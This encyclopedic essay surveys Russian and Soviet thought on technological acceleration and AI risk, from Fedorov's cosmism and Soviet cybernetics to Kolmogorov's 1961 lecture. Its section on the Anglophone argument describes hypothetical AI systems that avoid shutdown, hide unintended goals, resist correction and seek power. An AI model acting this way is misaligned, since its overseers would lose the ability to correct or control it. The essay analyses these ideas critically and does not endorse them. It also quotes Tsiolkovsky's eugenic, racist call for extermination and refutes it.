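# Russian and Soviet thought on technological acceleration and AI risk

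## The Russian traditions and the Anglophone argument they are compared with

Since the late nineteenth century, Russian and Soviet thinkers from several schools have asked where accelerating technology leads, what people should keep under control while it accelerates, and what humans are for once machines can do their work. They include a librarian, rocket engineers, mathematicians, historians and clergy. They never formed one movement and often disagreed on basic points. English-language writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) addresses many of the same questions from different premises. Its main concern is that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to control them.

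### From Fedorov to the national AI strategy

The Russian line of thought begins with cosmism, a name scholars gave in retrospect to thinkers who wanted humanity to master nature, overcome death and settle space. *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay in the magazine The Latecomer, describes the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) as the father of the movement. He thought the living had a duty to resurrect all the dead. Cosmism had readers and pupils, including the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, but no institute of its own. The geologist and Academy scientist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) gave the later debate its idea of the noosphere, a stage of the biosphere in which human thought and labour become a geological force.

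In 1955 Soviet scientists began to openly advocate cybernetics, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's science of control and communication in animals and machines. They hoped to use computers to run factories and eventually the whole economy. Two of their main centres were the Academy of Sciences' Computer Centre in Moscow and the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. In the 1970s some of them moved on to systems analysis, the use of formal models to compare policies for complex systems such as an economy or the climate. *The Unlikely Revolutionaries* (Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, 2019) recounts that American and Soviet scientists shared an institute for this work from 1972, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, and that Moscow acquired its own, the All-Union Institute for Systems Research, in 1976.

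After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Akop Nazaretyan, Alexander Panov, Andrey Korotayev, Leonid Grinin and others built a Russian version of Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one process. Their yearbook is called *Evolution*, and some of them calculate a date in this century at which the long acceleration must end. Transhumanists, who want to extend human life and abilities by technical means, organised in the 2000s, mostly in small private groups. One of them, Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, also studies how humanity might die out. Conservative thinkers want technology under national and religious authority, and their best-known meeting place is the Izborsky Club, which nationalist writers set up in 2012. The state took up the subject late. President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019 and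 amended it in February 2024.

The influence of one school on another is well documented in some cases and doubtful in others. The mathematician Nikita Moiseev, the leading figure in Soviet systems analysis of the biosphere, acknowledged that he took the idea of the noosphere from Vernadsky. Rindzevičiūtė notes that certain Soviet systems thinkers traced their approach back to cosmism, but also that officials remained suspicious of anyone who deferred to Western science. Claiming a Russian origin was therefore useful, which makes such claims weaker evidence of real influence than they appear.

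### What Soviet authors could say

The official doctrine, Marxism-Leninism, held that history moved by laws, through fixed stages, towards communism. It treated technical progress as good, and authors were expected to blame the damage on capitalism. Evgenii Fedorov (the geophysicist, not the philosopher) criticised the waste of the world's natural resources, but added that only a socialist society could put it right. Moiseev thought the political system was largely irrelevant to the problem. The contrast, which Rindzevičiūtė draws in *Soviet Policy Sciences and Earth System Governmentality*, gives a fair idea of the range of positions open to a well-placed scientist in the 1980s.

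The range of views had been far narrower. State censors vetted books and journals before they went to press. In 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's chief ideologists, banned contact with Western science, and over the next five years the authorities condemned genetics, relativity theory and cybernetics as pseudosciences. Military computing continued in secret. According to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), the engineer Anatoly Kitov read Wiener's banned book in a design bureau's closed library in 1951, and a philosophical dictionary still called the subject a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954. In 1955 Kitov, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov and a co-author published a defence of cybernetics, and within a few years the press was praising the field. Reformers then used its prestige. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* describes how scientists and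 engineers in the late 1950s attacked Stalinist dogma in the name of cybernetics and presented the computer as an objective teller of truth.

Much of the civilian side of this work took place in state-funded institutes of the Academy of Sciences, which protected some unorthodox people but limited what they could write about. Scholars who wrote directly about Soviet society immediately ran into official doctrine, but Rindzevičiūtė explains that those who described society as part of the Earth's "living matter" could study it outside Marxist-Leninist dogma. A respectful reference to Marx in these texts may therefore be only a formality, and an author's silence about political power or the Party's aims does not show that the author had no view of them.

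Censorship collapsed at the end of the 1980s, and research funding collapsed soon afterwards. The number of people employed in Russian research fell by more than half between 1990 and 2000, as scientists emigrated or left for better-paid work. Authors could publish what they liked about death, extinction or the end of history, but fewer of them had laboratories, students or a ministry that wanted their forecasts, so the later schools produced more books, essays and curve-fitting than experiments.

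### Upravlenie

Soviet writing on machines, enterprises and the biosphere shares the word *upravlenie* (управле́ние), which has no single English equivalent. OpenRussian's entry lists administration, management, governance, rule, control and operation, and also the government department that does the administering. The word can describe a driver's control of a car, France's rule over an island or an operating system's management of its memory. Soviet policy science applied the same theory of upravlenie to missiles and ministries. Rindzevičiūtė says the word meant "purposive governance" in that field, in which somebody sets a goal for a system, observes how it behaves, predicts where it is heading and corrects its course.

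Translators have to pick one English word for upravlenie, and their choices are inconsistent. The English title of Novikov (2009), *Structure of the theory of socio-economic systems management*, uses "management", but the journal printed the article under the heading "Control in Social and Economic Systems". Depending on the word chosen, a mathematician who proposes upravlenie of society can come across in English as a manager, a statesman or a would-be dictator, and it may not be clear from the Russian which is right.

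Russian *kontrol'* is also a false friend of English "control". *A Genealogy of Kontrol’ in Russia* (2016) points out that *kontrol'* means checking decisions that other people have made, whereas "control" means making the decisions and steering events. A Russian demand for *kontrol'* over AI may therefore be a demand for inspection. English-speaking researchers use "AI control" for a narrow technical aim (preventing a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad) and "AI governance" for laws and institutions. *Upravlenie* can cover both, so similar wording in English and Russian is poor evidence that the ideas match.

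In a paper for the Yale faculty in the 1970s, Moiseev suggested that "planned economy" was a contradiction in terms and proposed calling the economy guided (*napravliaemaia*) instead of governed (*upravliaemaia*). The difference sounds slight in English, but in Russian the change meant denying that the state could steer the economy to a chosen target. Moiseev worried about the consequences at home until he found that nobody in Moscow had noticed.

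### The Anglophone argument, step by step

The English-language argument starts from a claim about feedback. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. How to keep such machines under control has since become a field of research. Good was hopeful at the time, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early.

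The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its familiar name and a rough date. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said technology would cause it by creating entities more intelligent than humans. He expected the means to create them to exist within thirty years and the human era to end shortly afterwards. Nothing in the argument so far implies that the outcome must be bad, since a vastly superior intelligence might also be vastly kinder.

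In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here is skill at finding means to ends. A system could understand human morality perfectly well, predict exactly what people would object to, and still care only about producing as many paper clips as possible, because knowing what others value is not the same as valuing it. The thesis claims only that such combinations are possible, so nobody can count on intelligence alone to supply good goals. It does not claim that bad goals are likely. Much of the Russian disagreement with English-speaking authors is about this thesis.

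On this view, a wrong goal is dangerous because systems with very different goals would benefit from similar intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or avoid it, which leaves three other final states open. If values are assigned to the four states at random, the best state is among the three in three cases out of four, so avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. With a thousand states open instead of three, the proportion is close to one. The weak point is the random assignment, because developers train systems towards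 particular behaviour. The theorem does not show that training produces goals resembling a random draw, or a system that pursues any goal optimally.

Together, these claims lead to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers usually find mistakes in software by running it, then fix them. But a system that is more capable than its developers and has a goal they did not intend would have reason to hide that goal and resist correction, so trial and error might fail in the one case where it matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the bluntest recent statement of this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so nobody knows how to choose those goals, and that a superintelligence built with methods like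 today's would kill everyone. They want an international halt to its development.

Many Anglophone researchers reject parts of this. David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts the explosion because improvements tend to become harder to find as a field advances. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain governable by ordinary institutions. Doubting the explosion does not refute the conclusion, however. Alexey Turchin, in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), describes a route that needs neither self-improvement nor superintelligence, in which a nation state connects AI to its surveillance system, economic planning and nuclear weapons, and the combined system slowly drifts away from human purposes. Turchin also thinks a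 misaligned superintelligence may be less of a threat than others suppose, because it would gain little by killing people.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writers in both traditions use the word "singularity", but not always in the same sense. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that technical progress seemed to be approaching an essential singularity, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The technological singularity is an event of that kind, a point at which machines improve themselves faster than humans can follow. A mathematical singularity is only a date at which a formula gives an infinite value, and whether a growth curve has one depends on its form.

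A quantity x grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate stays constant. Then dx/dt = rx, and the doubling time is always ln 2 / r. It grows hyperbolically if its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x, so that dx/dt = x²/C. The solution is x = C/(t* − t), where t* is a fixed date, and each doubling takes half the time remaining before t*. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50; the hyperbola has C = 100 and t* = 100.

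| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Years to the next hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4 | no finite value | – |

For the first fifty years, an observer with rough data could hardly tell the hyperbolic curve from the exponential one. By year 99 they differ by a factor of about 25. An exponential curve, however fast it rises, has no date at which it becomes infinite, so people who speak of an exponential approach to a singularity are confusing the two kinds of growth.

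Good's reasoning is consistent with either course, or with neither. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and takes a year to design its successor, growth is exponential and has no end date. If the first design takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the design times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, at which point the formula breaks down. If each improvement is much harder than the last, progress slows.

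Panov and colleagues think evolution has entered a "blow-up regime" whose end point lies a few decades away at most. Because no real quantity can become infinite, they infer that the mode of evolution must change before that point, but the curve does not show what it will change into. Turchin nevertheless counts the convergence of such curves on the years around 2030 as one of five lines of evidence that dangerous AI may arrive by then. His inference also requires the premise that machines will drive the last stage of the acceleration, which fitting curves to past dates cannot establish.

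## Cosmism: bringing nature and death under human control

Nikolai Fedorov, the librarian who began the cosmist movement, believed that the living have a moral duty to bring the dead back to life, and he worked out from this what science would have to do. Like the other cosmists, he did not infer humanity's future from a growth curve. He published none of this himself. According to Siddiqi (2016), *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of Fedorov's *Philosophy of the Common Task* after his death and gave them away to a small circle of intellectuals. The rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the geologist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79) also believed that thinking beings have a role on the scale of the planet or the universe, though their reasons often contradict Fedorov's.

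### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov wrote his main manuscript, *The Question of Fraternity*, between the 1870s and the 1890s. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces it to the great droughts and famines of those decades. Fedorov thought that disease and death in general, like drought, were the work of a blind force. *Nikolai Fedorov (1829-1903)* quotes him as saying that nature has no purpose of its own and that it is up to people to give it one. If death serves no purpose, the fact that everyone has died so far is no reason to accept it. In Part IV of the manuscript, Fedorov calls people fatalists if they think science should only establish facts, recognising diseases without treating them.

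Fedorov thought it would be unjust for medicine to save only the living. He objected that each generation inherits what earlier generations suffered to build, enjoys it, and calls the result progress. Chepurin and Dubilet quote his names for this, "generational egoism" and "true hell". His argument does not depend on his religion. If it is wrong to secure comfort for some people through the deaths of others, it is hard to see why it becomes right when the others lived earlier. Mourning and monuments acknowledge what the living owe the dead, but do not bring them back. If resurrection ever became possible, those who refused to pursue it would have to justify their refusal.

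Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian who reinterpreted the doctrine of resurrection by changing one letter of the Russian word. Dobieszewski explains that *voskresenie* is the resurrection that God brings about for people, whereas *voskreshenie*, Fedorov's word, means raising the dead, which God does through people. On this view, Christ's resurrection began a task that everyone else has to finish. Fedorov expected this to end religious quarrels, because he thought believers and doubters would argue much less over a duty to help raise the dead than over whether the dead will rise.

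Fedorov thought that people would have to control what kills them before they could raise the dead. He called this the regulation of nature, or *upravlenie*. Villagers, he wrote, had once believed that they took part in the yearly return of plant and animal life. He wanted them to move from this imaginary *upravlenie* of the Sun's motion to real *upravlenie* of the Earth's. The projects that followed, as Siddiqi lists them, were regulating the weather and steering the Earth through space like a ship. Fedorov said humanity should be the crew of this ship, not idle passengers. In his plan, armies would supply the labour. Gelland (2023), in *A New Cosmist Moment*, notes that Fedorov wanted to keep their powers of mobilisation and use them for weather control and large public works.

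Fedorov thought existing science carried out only a "dead" resurrection, in which it collected bones, dried plants and fragments in museums and reconstructed the past in thought. In his view, science had stopped serving theology but now served trade. He wanted schools, museums and observatories built around cemeteries, with everyone taking part in research, until people could gather the scattered particles of their ancestors and rebuild them. People would stop having children and put that effort into resurrecting the dead.

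Under this plan, the dead could not all get their own matter back, because the same carbon atom may have belonged to several people in turn. A body is a particular person's mostly because of how its parts are arranged, and little of that arrangement survives in dust. Fedorov left these problems to future science. Siddiqi adds that the rebuilt bodies might not have looked human, which makes it even less clear in what sense the same people would have returned.

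Fedorov's plan to resurrect every generation led him to space travel. He had read the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and saw that Earth would be far too crowded if every generation lived on it at once. The resurrected would therefore need other worlds. Some of the particles needed to rebuild the dead might also have drifted into space. He regarded the hot-air balloon as an invitation to start looking for a way to get there.

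If resurrection turns out to be impossible, nobody can have a duty to achieve it. At most, there would be a duty to find out whether it is possible, and even that would take effort away from helping the living. Fedorov answered that poverty would last as long as death did, and that socialists who put wealth and poverty first had picked the smaller question. Someone short of food today could reasonably reply that hunger can be relieved long before death is abolished.

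### Whether anyone may refuse

Fedorov's common task included everybody. Siddiqi argues that this opens it to the charge of being "distinctly totalitarian", because the project would have no meaning unless every human being took part. Stepanova objects that it removes the individual personality from history, puts "the son of men" in its place and leaves no room for liberty. According to Chepurin and Dubilet, the political theorist Sergei Prozorov treats Fedorov as in part a forerunner of Stalinism, because both regarded human life as something to remake.

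Fedorov's defenders can quote him at length in reply. He took the family as his model for society because, ideally, feeling holds it together without outside force, and he preferred it to any union based on violence or law. He refused to call a society adult if it needed surveillance, coercion and punishment. *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* includes his statement that "only love liberates", since love makes people want to carry out their duty to others. Chepurin and Dubilet add that he objected to accepting some people's deaths in exchange for a better life for others, which is what Stalin's planners later did.

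This refutes the claim that Fedorov wanted force, but it leaves open what would happen to someone who was unmoved by love and stayed at home. In the same excerpts he rules out a right to work in the future society, because work on the common task is the duty of all without exception. Nobody asks the dead whether they want to come back, either. If a state adopted the programme without the love, nothing in it would limit the state's powers.

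### Tsiolkovsky's ethics of atoms

Tsiolkovsky is famous for the mathematics of rocket flight, but he wrote far more philosophy than engineering. He published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime, many of them at his own expense. Siddiqi finds in them a mixture of Christianity, theosophy and German speculation about matter and mind. They also contain an ethical argument that is nearly valid but has an appalling conclusion.

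In *New Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky starts from the claim that only atoms and their combinations exist. He holds that every atom takes part in life from time to time, and *Circles of New Knowledge* adds that each has taken part in the higher life of the universe infinitely many times. Atoms can feel, at least when they belong to an organism. An atom feels nothing between lives, so one life seems to it to follow directly on another. Tsiolkovsky concludes that death is an illusion. Several of his children died young, two by suicide, and Siddiqi thinks this belief largely explains why he showed so little grief.

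Tsiolkovsky based his ethics on self-interest. He held that a person is a collection of atoms that will later become parts of worms, cattle, other people and perhaps much happier beings on other planets. He reasoned that anyone who cares about their own future should therefore want the universe to contain no miserable lives that their atoms could become part of, and concluded that advanced beings ought to bring imperfect life to an end. In 1928 he called for a battle against the procreation of "defective people and animals". In an essay finished in 1918 he wrote that he did not want to live the life of "the lowest races", and that the good of every atom, including the atoms of a Papuan, required those races to die out.

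To test the reasoning, suppose an atom spends a share *p* of its living time in each kind of life, and each kind has a value *w*. The average value of its living time is then W = Σ *p·w*. Time between lives does not count, because the atom does not experience it.

| Kind of life | Value (*w*) | Share of living time | Share with no animals | Share with no animals or humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple animals | −2 | 50% | – | – |
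| Humans | 1 | 40% | 80% | – |
| Advanced beings | 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| **Average (W)** | | **0.4** | **2.8** | **10** |

Ending animal life raises the average from 0.4 to 2.8, as Tsiolkovsky would expect. But human lives, worth 1 each, are now below the average, so ending them raises it again. The rule can therefore justify ending lives that contain no suffering if they are worse off than others, and each removal makes a new group the worst off. Tsiolkovsky addressed his argument to superior people, but it would also allow a superior species to end human lives, including his.

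So the conclusion follows if the aim is to raise an atom's average and if death really does the victim no harm. The racial conclusion also requires the claim that some races lead worse lives by nature, which Tsiolkovsky assumed, as did many European eugenicists of his day. His premises give no reason to prefer killing to curing, since making a bad life better also raises the average. They also conflict with his own optimism. In a 1933 summary of his philosophy, he counted several million galaxies, each with several billion suns as good as ours, and he believed that the universe was on the whole blissful. If it is, the unhappy animals of one small planet take up almost none of an atom's living time, and exterminating them would barely raise its average.

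The weakest premise in Tsiolkovsky's argument is that a person should care what happens to their atoms. He himself describes an atom between lives as an "I" without any properties, which carries no memories into the next organism. A living body also exchanges much of its matter. If memory and character do not matter, a person is no more closely connected to the future of their own atoms than to the future of anyone else's, and self-interest becomes concern for every being that can feel. That concern does not justify treating the deaths of those beings as unreal.

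### The Biocosmists and Vernadsky's noosphere

For a few years after the Revolution, some people tried to turn such ideas into a political programme. The anarchist Alexander Svyatogor and the poet Alexander Yaroslavsky founded the Biocosmists in December 1920, under the slogan "Immortalism and Interplanetarism", according to the biographical note to Svyatogor's *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism Biocosmism*. Gelland quotes their manifesto, which demanded the right to exist for ever and the freedom to move in cosmic space. Fedorov had seen immortality as a debt to one's parents, but the Biocosmists claimed it as a right for themselves. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him. They published two short-lived journals, mostly of poems, and left little behind. Svyatogor later disappeared in a labour camp.

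Vernadsky's noosphere has lasted much better, because other scientists can check its core claim. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945), one of his last articles, he argued that humanity as a whole was becoming a powerful geological force. As chemical evidence, he noted that people were producing metallic iron, which is rare in nature, by the billion tons, and metallic aluminium, which he believed had never existed on Earth before. Geologists can test his claim about scale by comparing such quantities with what rivers, volcanoes and other organisms move, and later research has amply supported it.

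Vernadsky also thought evolution had been heading this way. *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas from Russian Cosmism to Synergy* (Tumarkina, 2023) describes his debt to the American scientist James Dwight Dana, who had noticed that nervous systems, and brains in particular, became more elaborate over the history of animal life. Vernadsky treated this as a general direction of evolution. That is much harder to establish than the tonnage of iron, since most living things thrive without a brain.

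The name "noosphere", which Vernadsky took from the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy, caused further trouble. It means "sphere of mind", but humans can be a geological force without being sensible. Clearing forests and fighting a world war change the chemistry of the planet as surely as careful management does. Vernadsky never settled whether the noosphere was the condition the Earth had already reached or a better one still to come, and he did not say who would act for humanity as a whole, or how. He admitted that he could not explain how thought, which is not a form of energy, could alter material processes. He ended the article by declaring that democratic ideals were in tune with the laws of nature, which he hoped but had not shown. Moiseev later tried to fill some of these gaps with mathematical models of the biosphere.

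### Ilyenkov's dying universe

In the 1950s Ilyenkov wrote an essay that went beyond anything in Vernadsky, arguing that thinking beings have a duty to destroy themselves. It appeared only at the end of the 1980s, after his death. The editors of the English translation, *Cosmology of the Spirit* (2017), say it was too heretical to print in his lifetime because it was so speculative, not because it criticised the Soviet Union. Ilyenkov drew on Spinoza, Hegel and Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels.

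Ilyenkov starts from the claim that there can be no matter without thought. In an infinite universe, he says, matter is always producing thinking brains somewhere, so thought is a permanent attribute, in Spinoza's sense, of matter as a whole, though not of every piece of it. He also holds that nothing higher than thought can develop. If a form of organisation stood above thought as life stands above chemistry, he argues, it would obey laws that thought could never grasp, and accepting that possibility would mean accepting God under another name. This argument is weak, because something can exist even if its existence would be inconvenient for philosophy. Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out a machine that thought as people do, but faster and better.

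Ilyenkov then asks how humanity will end. Engels had expected the Sun to cool and the last people to freeze near the equator. Ilyenkov, writing in the 1950s, thinks this underestimates human ability, since people have already learned to release energy from the atom and would hardly die of cold "like a helpless puppy". But he thinks they could not survive the heat of a new nebula from which stars and planets form.

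Ilyenkov drew on the physicists' theory of heat death, in which stars radiate their energy into space and it spreads out until everything has the same temperature and nothing more can happen. He reasoned that if this were the only process at work, an infinitely old universe would have run down long ago. Since it has not, some reverse process must gather the scattered energy together again. Nobody had found this process, and he suggested that nobody could by studying lifeless matter alone, because thought was the missing part of the process.

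Ilyenkov hypothesised that thinking beings, at the height of their powers, would notice that their part of the universe was dying and deliberately set off an explosion. Burning breaks up chemical structures and releases a little energy, while splitting atomic nuclei releases far more. Ilyenkov reasoned that the smaller and simpler the structure these beings destroyed, the more energy they would release, until destroying something almost infinitely small started a chain reaction that turned a whole region of cold matter into hot gas. The explosion would kill the beings who caused it, but new stars would form from the gas, and eventually new minds. In Ilyenkov's words, the thinking spirit thereby "returns its old debt to nature".

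Both Fedorov and Ilyenkov write of a debt, but Fedorov has those who owe it defeat nature to save their parents, while Ilyenkov has them die to save nature. Ilyenkov's proposal fails as physics. Cosmologists now date the hot, dense beginning of the observable universe to about 13.8 billion years ago, so the fact that it has not yet run down needs no special explanation. A chain reaction can release only energy that is already available, and a universe close to heat death has hardly any. Two examples also do not show that the yield grows without limit.

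Ilyenkov's philosophy also has a gap, because he wants the sacrifice to be both a conscious act and a link in an "iron" necessity. If people could refuse, the universe's renewal would not be guaranteed, but if they could not, it would be odd to call the act a sacrifice. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek makes a related objection, that Ilyenkov leaves out the "radical negativity" at the heart of being a subject (roughly, the power to say no), and that it returns as a fantasy of total destruction. Voznyak and Lymonchenko's *Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmological Reflections* (2020) discusses this objection and replies that Ilyenkov was asking a different question, about the place and mission of mind in the universe. In any case, Ilyenkov did not expect his readers to act on the idea. He placed the explosion millions of years in the future, after the arrival of a classless society, and thought the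 idea had only aesthetic value for the present.

### One tradition or several

None of these writers called himself a Russian cosmist. According to Siddiqi, the term dates from about 1970, when it appeared in an encyclopaedia article on Vernadsky. A group led by Svetlana Semenova took it up in articles about Fedorov in the late 1970s, and the literature on cosmism grew enormously in the 1990s. Siddiqi calls cosmism an invented tradition. He draws on the German scholar Michael Hagemeister, who wrote the study *Nikolaj Fedorov* (1989). George Young uses the label in *Russian Cosmists* (2012). He writes about the ideas sympathetically but with some distance, and warns that some would call their authors "kooky".

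The best-known claim about Fedorov's influence, that he inspired Tsiolkovsky's interest in space travel, is also the weakest. As a teenager in Moscow in the 1870s, Tsiolkovsky used a library where Fedorov worked, and many accounts have Fedorov teaching him there. Tumarkina still calls him Fedorov's student. Siddiqi checked the pencilled notes for Tsiolkovsky's autobiography and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" the librarian, which became "met" in the version published in 1939, after his death. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with the idea of space travel. Siddiqi also thinks that Vernadsky had probably never heard of Fedorov, and he found no hint of cosmist inspiration in hundreds of memoirs about the Soviet space programme.

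Defenders reply that a tradition can exist before it has a name. Anastasia Gacheva's *Russian Cosmism in Ideas and Persons* (2019) presents cosmism as an original current of Russian philosophy and science, united by ideas such as active evolution and the regulation of nature. Fedorov did have followers in the 1920s, but they left few written references because he was banned. Tumarkina recalls that the authorities deported Valerian Muravyov and Alexander Gorsky, who both died, and shot Nikolai Setnitsky.

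The reply works for that small circle, but repression cannot explain why Tsiolkovsky, who published dozens of philosophical pamphlets, never mentioned Fedorov in them apart from the one remark about the library. The shared ideas are also less similar than they look. Fedorov thought death was the greatest evil and wanted to bring back everyone who had died, while Tsiolkovsky thought death was an illusion, so there was nobody to bring back, and Ilyenkov thought it was inevitable and tried to make it useful. All three believed that thinking beings have a role in the universe and will need great power over nature to perform it, but so did many Europeans of the period who had never read a Russian book.

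Whatever its origins, cosmism is now established as a single tradition in Russian intellectual life. In 1998, during a national crisis, one of its advocates wrote that Tsiolkovsky's heritage could become a basis for reviving Russia's "spiritual identity". The Izborsky Club has since used cosmism for a similar purpose.

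## The Soviet debate on whether machines could think and replace people

Ilyenkov, who had earlier proposed that thinking beings should rekindle a dying universe, spent much of the 1960s arguing that machines would not think. He had many opponents, because the Soviet authorities had by then gone from condemning cybernetics to supporting it.

### How the question became public

Critics in the early 1950s said that cybernetics reduced the brain to a mechanism and served capitalists who dreamed of replacing workers with machines that could not strike. The Soviet armed forces needed computers for air defence and rocketry, and saying so became easier after Stalin died in 1953. *Voprosy filosofii*, the philosophy journal that had attacked cybernetics in 1953, printed the defence by Kitov, Lyapunov and their co-author two years later. The same issue carried a friendly introduction by the Marxist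 philosopher Ernst Kolman, which came out in Czech as *Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman, 1956). In January 1959 the admiral and radio engineer Aksel Berg took charge of a new Scientific Council on Cybernetics at the Academy of Sciences. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme promised to use cybernetics widely in industry and planning.

Official favour did not settle the first complaint. If one science covered control in animals, machines and societies, its defenders had to say whether the likeness extended to thought. Marxist doctrine could support either answer. As materialists, Marxists held that thought is a property of organised matter, so a machine would not need a soul to think. But they also held that higher forms of matter obey their own laws, and that consciousness grew out of people working together. Since both sides could claim to be orthodox, they could argue in print. *Cybernetics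 Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) collected some of these arguments. In the foreword, the editors cautiously held that machines do mental work only because people designed them for a purpose, and that this would remain true even of machines that reproduced and improved themselves.

### Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life"

Andrei Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern axioms, took the boldest position, though he had earlier been a sceptic. Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, writes that Kolmogorov gave his lecture "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961, and that it met with both great sympathy and fierce opposition.

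Engels had defined life as the way in which protein bodies exist. Kolmogorov thought this reasonable while people knew only life on Earth, but space travellers might meet beings made of something else, so he wanted a definition based on what a system does. For example, he suggested that a system thinks if one can hold an intelligent discussion with it about problems of modern science or literature. He argued that anyone who accepts a definition of this kind has to accept that artificial thinking beings are possible in principle, because it does not mention what the system is made of. He admitted that nobody yet had exact definitions of will, thought or emotion. He found Alan Turing's version of the question, whether one could build a machine indistinguishable from a person, elegant but too narrow, because a new form of life might be as highly organised as people and look like mould spread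 over rocks.

Some critics based their case on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some meaningful questions undecided. They inferred that a machine, because it follows formal rules, must fail where a person can succeed. Kolmogorov replied that this compares a real machine with an imaginary person who can answer any question and carry out calculations of any length. He joked that to produce such a person, humanity would have to settle the stars and pass its calculations down forever. Tondl agreed that people have no general method for solving such problems either, and added that machines can imitate the approximation and trial and error that people use instead.

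Other critics pointed to the size of the brain, whose cortex has about ten billion nerve cells. Kolmogorov answered that conscious thought handles little information. He argued that a slalom racer processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking, so a machine might need far fewer parts to imitate reasoning than to imitate the whole brain.

Kolmogorov also tried to show that a mind could be finite and still inexhaustible. Three switches with two positions each have 2³ = 8 combinations, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that answer yes or no to each combination. Five switches have 32 combinations and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 such rules. A person could write out all the rules for three switches but not for five. He called a number small if one can go through all the arrangements of that many elements, medium if one can only go through the elements, and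 large if one can do neither but can still devise a notation for them. He put the rough limits for a person at 3, 1,000 and 10¹⁰⁰, and for a machine at 10, 10¹⁰ and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. These numbers are all finite, but even a machine soon cannot try every possibility and has to find its answers some other way, as people do.

Kolmogorov's remarks on goals matter most for the later argument about risk. Cyberneticians usually defined their subject as the study of systems with a given goal. He thought this definition left out how such systems arise, since nobody outside an evolving species sets its goals, and those goals change as it evolves. Anyone imitating life in automata would have to allow for this too. This implies that a machine could end up with goals its designers had not chosen, but Kolmogorov did not treat that as a danger. He praised a witty story by Stanislav Lem about a machine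 that wants to control humanity, then immediately disputed the novelist Ivan Yefremov's view that all highly organised beings must have two eyes and a nose. He called people's fear that automata might imitate them "silly and senseless".

But Kolmogorov had no patience with exaggerated claims. American engineers had stored about seventy cowboy songs and hymns in a computer. The machine took four notes, found every place where that sequence occurred, picked one at random and copied the next note. When it matched seven notes instead of four, it reproduced an existing song, and when it matched only two, its melodies were aimless. Kolmogorov objected that this imitated only the outward features of composing, because nobody could yet say how a being that needs music differs from one that does not.

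### What his critics got right

Kolman, who had helped to rehabilitate cybernetics, called his reply "Machine Cannot Live, and Mold Cannot Think!" He complained that one can prove anything by stretching definitions, and gave the example that dogs and chairs both have four legs. He argued that a machine that writes its own program does so because people programmed it to, and quoted Kolmogorov's own statement, in an encyclopaedia article, that machines carry out only auxiliary operations for purposes set by people. Yet he conceded the main point, writing that if science ever managed to describe perception, emotion and will formally, no fundamental obstacle to reproducing them would remain, though he insisted that this was only a hypothesis, and a remote one.

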